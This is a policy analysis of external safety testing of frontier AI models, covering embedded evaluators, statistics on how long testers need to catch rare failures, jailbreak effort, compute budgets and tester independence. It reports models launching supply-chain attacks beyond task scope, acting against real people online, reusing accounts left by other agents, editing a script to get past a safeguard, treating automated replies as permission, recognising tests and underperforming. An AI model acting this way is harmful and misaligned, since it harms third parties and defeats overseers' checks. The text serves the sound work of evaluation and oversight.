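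A company that dislikes the results can let a fixed-term agreement expire or offer a narrower one next time, without expelling anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Amodei has asked governments to impose embedding on other companies, which also suggests that pledges alone may not last. A legal minimum of four weeks would be narrower than what either company has promised, but a company could not drop it after a bad report.

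### Embedding and the testing window

Embedded evaluators could replace a release test only if they covered the same risks, and OpenAI's current assessors do not. They work on alignment, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests, and none of their assignments is devoted to biological weapons. OpenAI would still need specialists such as SecureBio to test that risk. Someone also has to attack the released version of the safeguards, which the developer may finish only shortly before launch.

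Brundage and colleagues would also keep the release test. Their scheme combines periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance with continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing ones. New releases and serious incidents would also trigger reviews. A four-week minimum could set the length of the review before a major release, while the rest of the scheme covered the months between releases.

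The two approaches compete for evaluators. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI, long enough to staff four consecutive four-week release tests. If every frontier developer hosted several such teams, release tests elsewhere might become even harder to arrange. This would affect smaller developers most, because they are less likely to attract or afford permanent evaluators.

But embedded evaluators could also make a release test more useful. They could confirm that the snapshot sent to external testers matches the model the company plans to launch, warn the testers about problems seen in internal use, and check fixes after the testers leave. They could record when broad internal deployment begins, which would make a rule based on that date enforceable.

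A developer with good embedded evaluators might reasonably ask for a shorter testing window, since some of the work would already be done. But once it had the shorter window, it could let the embedding lapse. A regulator could guard against this by granting the reduction one release at a time, after the embedded evaluators confirm what they tested and that they still have access.

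## How much time testers need to find serious failures

The time testers need depends heavily on how often the model fails. This applies both to evaluators inside a company, who may have months, and to visiting testers, who have days or weeks. Testers will probably find a behaviour on the first day if it appears in a third of runs. They can easily miss one that appears once in 10,000 runs, even in a month of testing, unless they have a lot of computing power or a good idea of where to look.

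### Common failures and rare ones

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies to any test whose runs do not influence one another. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it misbehaves in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testers need more runs to find failures that occur less often. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes simulated security tests that UK AISI ran on the model before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, even though that software was outside the scope of its task. At that rate, ten runs have about a 97% chance of including at least one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol,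 an older model, completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs, so ten runs of that model would have only about a 48% chance of including one.

Finding rare failures takes far more runs. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs, a 63% chance in 10,000 runs, and a 95% chance in about 30,000.

| Failure | Rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance in 500 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
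|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 97% | Almost 100% | 9 |
| Supply-chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% | Almost 100% | 47 |
| Attack on outside targets despite clearer instructions, GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 4% | 87% | About 750 |
| Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 1,595 | 0.6% | 27% | About 4,800 |
| Invented example | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

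The 0.4% rate comes from the 500 runs in which UK AISI more clearly ruled out internet access. A few lines in the prompt can therefore make the same failure common or rare in the same model. Testers who use only one version of the instructions may get a very misleading rate, however many runs they do.

The coding figure comes from OpenAI, which simulated 54,218 of its own internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged cases were quite different. In one, the model used a service's credentials to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get past a safeguard. If one particular kind of misbehaviour occurred once in all those tasks, a tester would need about 160,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing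 it. Few outside organisations could run that many, so they may learn more about very rare failures by reading the transcripts the developer has already flagged.

When testers see no failures, they usually estimate how high the true failure rate could be by finding the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If users then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day.

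The rule is rough only when *n* is very small. The exact bound is 26% after ten clean runs and 45% after five. So few runs are normal in tests of long tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, UK AISI averaged ten runs for its newest models at the largest computing budget and five for several older ones. A model that failed to finish in all five could still have a success rate as high as 45%.

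### From runs to days

The number of days testers need depends on how long each run takes and how many runs they can do at once. Suppose they need 750 runs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.4% of runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra solved UK AISI's hardest network simulation, its runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. At those medians, 750 runs would take 133 days if done ten at a time and 13 days if done 100 at a time. They would cost about $320,000 either way.

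An organisation with enough money and computing power can therefore finish in two weeks what a smaller one could not finish in four months. If the developer caps total queries rather than queries per day, extra days do not allow more runs. Testers who wait for the public version may do no better. Charnock and colleagues warn that its rate limits can leave them with too few samples for a statistically significant result.

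These calculations assume that runs are independent, but some of UK AISI's runs in July 2026 were not. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The test was a routine comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model tries to break into), with 122 runs across seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

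Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no incidents in the remaining 44 runs, about nine each. But a model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of nine clean runs, so the test was too small to show that any one of the five was safer.

The bad runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The nine bad runs therefore provide less evidence about Mythos 5's usual behaviour than nine independent failures would.

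The incident also shows that a failure can go unnoticed for days. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour and reviewed the rest over the following hours and days. A tester with three days could have triggered the same behaviour and left without knowing. The institute is now adding monitoring of tests as they run, which should shorten this delay.

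The pass rate, the share of tasks a model completes, would not have revealed the problem. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that two models with similar pass rates may differ in safety, because one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. Doing many runs therefore helps only if someone has time to read the transcripts.

### Hours needed to break a safeguard

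Attacks on safeguards are even less like random sampling. A tester who fails can learn from the model's reply and improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise over time. But the tester may learn little more from a hundred variations on a bad idea than from the first. Testers may exploit a weakness they already know about at once, and they will miss any that none of them thinks of, however long they work. Skill and access can therefore matter more than extra days of testing.

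UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The first jailbreak relied on a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer to develop a similar attack.

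Seven hours is less than one working day, but the safeguards improved enough in six months to multiply the work by about 40. A few more improvements of that size would put a successful attack beyond any short test. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but as an illustration, a later safeguard might take an expert 280 hours on average, which is 40 times seven. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the chance of breaking a safeguard within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time needed.

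| Testing effort, with 8-hour days | Expert hours | Chance of breaking a 7-hour safeguard | Chance of breaking a 280-hour safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, 1 day | 8 | 68% | 3% |
| One expert, 3 days | 24 | 97% | 8% |
| Five experts, 3 days | 120 | Almost 100% | 35% |
| One expert, 20 days | 160 | Almost 100% | 44% |
| Five experts, 20 days | 800 | Almost 100% | 94% |

Working beyond three days helps the experts little against the weaker safeguard but a great deal against the stronger one. A larger team also helps a great deal against the stronger safeguard, where five experts working for three days do almost as well as one working for 20 days. Real teams would probably do somewhat worse than the results in the table, because colleagues often try the same ideas.

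The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a new model probably has one too. Measuring how much work it takes to find is more useful than confirming that it exists. A tester who fails to break a safeguard in 24 expert hours can report only that it takes longer than that, which does not distinguish a 30-hour safeguard from a 300-hour one. A longer test can distinguish them, even if it ends without a jailbreak. The test report should therefore give expert hours as well as dates.

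The time needed also varies a lot between models and subjects. UK AISI found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Testers often found it much easier to get answers to harmful requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A rule that gives testers the same 20 days for every highly capable model will allow more time than they need for some safeguards and much less than they need for others.

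### Skill, computing power and the score

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or the testers may have set it up badly. UK AISI found that two weeks of concentrated work on the prompts, tools and agent software around one leading model raised the model's success rate on the institute's cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The computing limit stayed at 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt.

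This is about the closest UK AISI's published figures come to measuring the value of testing time. Two weeks is half of the proposed minimum, and a tester with three days could not have done the same work. But the institute reports only the final result, so the figures don't show whether most of the gain came in the first few days or whether another two weeks would have added as much again.

With better software, a skilled team can also get the same result using much less computing power. The institute's best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

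A larger budget raises scores too. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that UK AISI and Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

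At 50 million tokens, the average run cost UK AISI around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Testers can buy this kind of improvement without waiting several weeks if the developer allows enough queries. The total cost grows quickly, though, because testers need to repeat many tasks many times.

The token budget for a test can change what testers conclude about a model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about two hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the increase than older ones, so a fixed budget understates the progress between them.

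More compute does not improve scores on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. UK AISI reports that in its own experiments every model levelled off on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, within its usual compute budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. METR's results also suggest that some software tasks stop benefiting from very large budgets. Testers can use a plateau in scores to decide when to stop. If scores are still rising when the testing period ends, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

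### Long tasks take longer to test

As models take on longer tasks, each run takes up more of the testing window. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

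The institute's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, represents a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. The earlier limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of its successful runs. At the same speed, a run of a billion tokens would take almost nine days. UK AISI reports that one recent model has already used up to a billion tokens on a test that involves rebuilding existing software.

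Testers can do several runs at once, but each run still takes as long as the model needs to finish it. A testing period of 14 calendar days is too short to repeat a nine-day run that fails because of a broken tool, but 28 days is enough. Newer models may complete the same task faster, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on a task that took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. But the hardest tests will also get longer, because short ones no longer show the limits of the best models.

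Building those tests takes longer than any proposed window. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it could finish, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

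Despite five months of preparation and help from outside security specialists, a misconfigured router in the simulation gave both models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the two newer models still appear much more capable. But the result does not show whether they could have broken in from the intended starting point.

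UK AISI's narrower cybersecurity tests also have few difficult tasks left, with only six that would take a person eight hours or more. Without a token limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. It keeps the limit partly so that it can still compare them. A tester using such a suite may finish in days and learn little about the most the model can do. To use a four-week window well, an organisation needs to build harder tests in the months before it, which requires steady funding as well as access.

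### Models that recognise tests

Extra runs reduce random error, but they do not correct for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing, 30,000 runs could produce no failures, just as 30 could. The rule of three would give a very low upper bound on the failure rate in tests but no useful bound on the rate in ordinary use.

UK AISI said the main limitation of its 29.2% result was that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or hold back if it thinks someone is watching. The model also often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning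 that the reply was probably automated. The institute would need to run different versions of the test to find out how much that reply contributed to the rate.

Apollo Research counts how often models mention that they are in an alignment test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples and an early version of GPT-5.5 in 43%. Astra did so in about half at its highest reasoning setting. A tester could discard those samples, but would then have fewer left to bound the failure rate. If 1,000 samples showed no failures, discarding 16% would leave 840 and raise the upper bound from 0.3% to about 0.36%. Discarding 43% would leave 570 and raise it to about 0.53%.

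That is a small loss if only the discarded samples are affected. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the remaining samples could be affected too. The fall from 43% to 16% might mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, or that it mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

Deliberate underperformance is a related difficulty. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Models could also underperform when instructed to. The institute's detection methods became less accurate on a longer and more complex task.

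When a model recognises that it is being tested, testers need a more realistic test, and Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that building one is slow. More days would then help only if the testers used them to redesign the test. Access to records of the model's real work inside the company might help more, because that work involved no test to recognise.

### Automated attacks and smarter stopping

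Software can do some of the search much faster than people can. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train and test its models. It takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from a different attacker, not used in training, to check that a model has not merely learned to resist GPT-Red.

OpenAI's results also show why automation is becoming necessary. OpenAI tested its defence against indirect prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. It reports that the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attack were independent, the number of attempts a tester needs for a 95% chance of at least one successful attack would have risen from about 78 to about 1,400. A person writing every attack by hand could make 78 attempts within a short window but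 would struggle to make 1,400, which software could do.

Automated methods can also work against strong safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A testing organisation that brings such a tool on the first day could need much less time than one that starts with manual attacks. But the developer can run the same kind of tool before outside testing begins, as OpenAI already does with GPT-Red. The flaws left for outside testers may therefore be those that automated attacks tend to miss.

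Testers can also avoid wasting runs. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national AI evaluation institute suggests that teams with little time first decide which results would change the next decision, then begin with light tests and go deeper where they see a signal. This is sensible, but a light test may miss a rare failure, so teams that follow the advice should report which areas received only light tests.

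Past incidents can also save time. UK AISI knew from them what sort of behaviour to look for in its supply-chain test of Astra, and it believes it can expand this method substantially. But the institute also says that a full assessment requires finding failures no earlier model has shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question". No formula gives the number of days needed for that, because nobody can estimate how often a failure will occur if they haven't thought of it.

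### Four weeks on a calendar

For a team that already has its tests, 20 business days is enough for one thorough round of work. If the testers spend ten days on elicitation, as UK AISI did, they have ten left. A dozen runs as long as Astra's on Zero Energy would take about two days in parallel, and somewhat more if a few ran slowly. The testers could then fix a fault, repeat the runs and still have about a week to read transcripts and write the report. A team with three days would have to use its standard set-up and do the long runs only once, and it would probably have to finish reading the transcripts after the window closed.

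Four weeks may also allow several rounds of repairs to a safeguard. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. They met roughly once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At that pace, a four-week window would allow about three or four exchanges of findings and fixes, compared with one in an eight-day window. Some repairs are quick. One attack exploited a security flaw in ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day after it was reported.

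This makes four weeks a plausible length for testing a major new model, but it does not show that 20 days is better than 15 or 30. UK AISI varied the number of tokens in its computing experiments, not the number of days, and it had no one-week or four-week group to compare with its two weeks of elicitation. Its jailbreak times come from two different models, each attacked once. Charnock and colleagues make a convincing case for longer windows, but they do not measure how many more flaws testers find with the extra time.

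A direct experiment would give equally skilled teams one, two or four weeks with the same model and count the serious flaws each team found. To separate the effect of time from the effect of computing, the organisers would need to run it twice, once with the same daily computing budget for every team and once with the same total budget. They could use an older model to avoid delaying a release, and plant some flaws in advance to measure what every team missed. UK AISI has already used an auditing game, an exercise in which one team hides a problem and another looks for it, to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. A similar game with different deadlines would give regulators better evidence for choosing the number of testing days than they have now.

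## What makes a testing organisation independent

A month of testing a model is of little use if the developer can steer the tests or suppress the results. The European code forbids outside evaluators to depend on the developer, but that condition is too broad to check directly. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) breaks independence into smaller questions: how developers choose and pay the testers, who sets the scope and methods, what access the testers get, and who decides which results to report. A reviewer can answer most of these from contracts, accounts and staff records.

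### Ownership, payment and other business

An owner can bias a testing organisation without editing its reports, because it can appoint the director, cut the budget or close the organisation. A rule can forbid developers from holding shares in a tester or seats on its board. The ban should also cover rivals of the developer whose model is being tested, since they gain if that model gets a bad report.

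Payment is harder to forbid because someone has to fund the work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. The company says no payment depends on the results.

That condition is necessary, but it protects only the current fee. Suppose a tester earns $500,000 per test and does four tests a year for one developer. If a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the tester loses an expected $600,000 of next year's income, more than it earns from the test itself. It can avoid this loss without falsifying anything, by wording a finding mildly or leaving out a doubtful one. Limiting the share of income that a tester may receive from one developer would reduce the temptation, as would a long contract that the developer cannot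 cancel.

Free computing is also a form of payment. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant number of free tokens. These can be valuable, because a long series of tests on a frontier model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Testers should disclose the value of free computing along with their fees.

Other business with the developer can give a tester a stronger motive to overlook problems than the test fee does. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, is also its commercial partner. A rule against "significant" other business would need a number to be enforceable. It would need a dollar limit as well as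 a limit on the share of revenue, because a $100 million contract is a small part of a large consultancy's income but still worth protecting.

### Shares, jobs and friendships

Individual testers may have their own reasons to go easy on a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some testers come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are testing. Personal ties can also bias a tester against the developer, for instance if a former employee has a grudge or owns shares in a competitor.

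Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which works even when the person cannot sell the shares. A regulator could also require a waiting period, such as a year, before anyone who worked on a test may join the developer whose model they tested. A much longer ban would make the work less attractive to specialists, who are already scarce.

Independence rules cannot sensibly forbid friendships between testers and AI company staff. NPR reports that METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies. METR has disclosed that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account, and the testing organisation can ask a colleague without such ties to review the conclusions.

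### Methods and test data

A developer can influence a test's result by choosing what gets tested. It might direct testers to risks it has already dealt with, or rule out the kind of attack most likely to succeed. Ee and colleagues therefore want outside testers to have enough authority over methods and scope. They also want official guidelines to specify the outcomes of a test instead of its techniques, because techniques soon go out of date. Under a simple rule, testers would choose their own methods and would have to list in their report every test the developer refused to allow.

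Testers who choose their own methods may still not control the conclusions. The outside testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the company's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the internal reports. A tester could find what it considered a serious flaw and have no say in how the company classified it.

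Developers can also spoil a test by training the model on its questions, which may raise the score without making the model safer. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models do better on the tasks that others have seen. It puts marker strings in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It also gives developers only overall scores, which makes it hard to train for particular tasks. NIST, the American standards institute, takes a similar precaution in a voluntary testing programme it launched in July 2026. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the programme gives models blind data that NIST does not intend for training.

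Secrecy has drawbacks, though. A developer needs to see a successful attack to fix the flaw, and after the break-ins of 2026 it may want to watch dangerous tests as they run. Testers can give the developer the prompts that worked and keep others back for a retest. Software could monitor a dangerous test and stop it without storing the contents.

### Who controls publication

The developer has a last chance to influence a result when the testers want to publish it. The table shows the arrangements that the Future of Life Institute recorded in its 2025 comparison, partly from the companies' survey answers.

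| Developer and model | Publication by testers | Developer's own summary | Storage of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review, with possible redaction | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Needs prior approval for tests before release | Yes, after testers check the facts | None on request, if technically feasible |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Company experts write the reports | None, but testers share some results by agreement |
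| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review, with possible redaction | Not stated | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Free after release | Not stated | None |

The companies hold themselves to stricter rules on test data than on publication. A developer that writes its own summary can quote only the reassuring part of a finding, and readers cannot correct for a misleading summary unless the tester also publishes. OpenAI lets testers check its summaries for accuracy but has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Z.ai has the most permissive publication policy, but the only tester it named is a Chinese government body.

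OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers need written approval to publish research from pre-release tests. The terms of the agreement are confidential, and so are the outputs of any model version that isn't publicly available. A version without safeguards may never be released, so a tester could need OpenAI's permission to publish results from it long after the main model's launch. One excerpt ends the general duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

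OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such reviews. Even if a developer never uses its right to block publication, testers may leave out anything they expect it to block. SecureBio has a better arrangement because it controls the analysis and tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

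### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 covers many of these points for embedded evaluators. The first of its five conditions is independence. Frontier companies would not be allowed to own evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie payment to findings. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, and would have to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Because the limits apply to frontier companies in general, they would also disqualify an evaluator owned by a rival, which the control condition in AEF-1 would not. The second condition would require companies to embed several organisations, each with deep technical knowledge of its subject, and let them report disagreements.

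The signatories want evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without a filter, and allow them to publish their findings and evidence. Companies should redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety.

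Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, when they choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. Their funding should be secure enough to continue after such conclusions. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This includes systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

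These conditions protect publication much more strongly than OpenAI's contract excerpts, which require advance approval and set no deadline for giving it. The letter is less exact on other points, with no limit on staff shareholdings or later jobs beyond the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts, and no mention of who may see test questions. Most importantly, the company can still choose and pay its evaluators, as long as payment does not depend on the results. The signatories present the list as incomplete and want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable.

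### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that choosing and paying your own auditor matters comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire outside auditors to measure their emissions every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

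Under the old system, some auditors had probably not taken all the readings, despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than the cost of taking the readings.

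| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the plant | 45,000 rupees on average, from a central pool |
| Announced risk of a back-check | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The researchers measured false reporting by having engineering colleges repeat the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. At plants under the old system, 56% of these back-checks were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported that almost 85% of their readings were. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

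The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure that puts different pollutants on a common scale). The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks. They added this bonus to random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

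Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, they still found more truthful reporting under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

A second instrument can measure a factory's true emissions, but rerunning the same AI tests cannot show that the testers searched hard enough for flaws. Bonuses for accuracy are also difficult to design, because paying per flaw would encourage testers to report trivial ones. Plants in Gujarat also had good reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them the year before the study.

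We therefore can't use the 29% figure to estimate how often AI testers mislead the public. The failure of Gujarat's old safeguards is more relevant. The state had rules on auditors' qualifications, certificates and rotation, but these did not produce honest reports while the plants chose and paid the auditors. The European code also sets qualifications for outside evaluators and usually leaves the developer to appoint them.

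### Four borderline cases

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested GPT-5 for several kinds of harm. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and OpenAI sells its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team could meet AEF-1's condition on control, because OpenAI does not control Microsoft. It would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business, and also the one on ownership if Microsoft counts as a frontier company. The signatories seem to assume that Microsoft does count as one when they cite its chief executive's support for embedding.

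Microsoft's test should not count towards a minimum of two independent organisations, because Microsoft profits from a successful launch. It also has a reason to look for faults, since they could harm its own customers, and OpenAI should keep using its help.

The independence of a paid contractor such as Apollo Research is harder to judge. Apollo asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. But it can still hope for another contract. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

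Apollo publicly declined to treat its results on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra as evidence of good alignment, which is some evidence that a contractor can resist this pressure. Such a contractor could reasonably count towards the minimum if it disclosed its income from the developer and kept it below a set share of its total income.

An unpaid non-profit such as METR can also depend on developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could leave the project without public notice before approving that information for release.

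METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the project and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These compromises are fairly modest, and METR disclosed them, but they show how a tester that takes no fee may still soften its report to keep its access.

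Confidentiality can make a tester's dependence on developers harder to see. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including its funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. A non-profit like METR should count as independent if it discloses its conflicts and the developer cannot block its conclusions. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met this standard, because OpenAI had to approve the published account.

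Government institutes usually depend least on developers for money, and their work can also be useful to developers. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US institute CAISI and UK AISI with work that led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. But both institutes still need developers' consent to test unreleased models, so they have a similar reason to stay on good terms with them.

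An evaluator with the legal power to demand access would not have to accept a weak agreement to see a model. Draft European rules would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

A government may want to influence a test to help a national company succeed, or to keep a dangerous finding secret so that its security services can use it. The Chinese body that tested Z.ai's model is subordinate to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and an industry ministry generally wants its country's companies to do well. A government institute should therefore count as independent only if officials responsible for promoting the industry cannot control its methods or suppress its results.

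### Who should choose and pay the testers

Donations can make testers financially independent of developers, and METR relies mainly on donations. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support all the testing that frontier models need. They propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

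Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million, enough to support many teams. By comparison, CAISI's budget is $15 million. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so a levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

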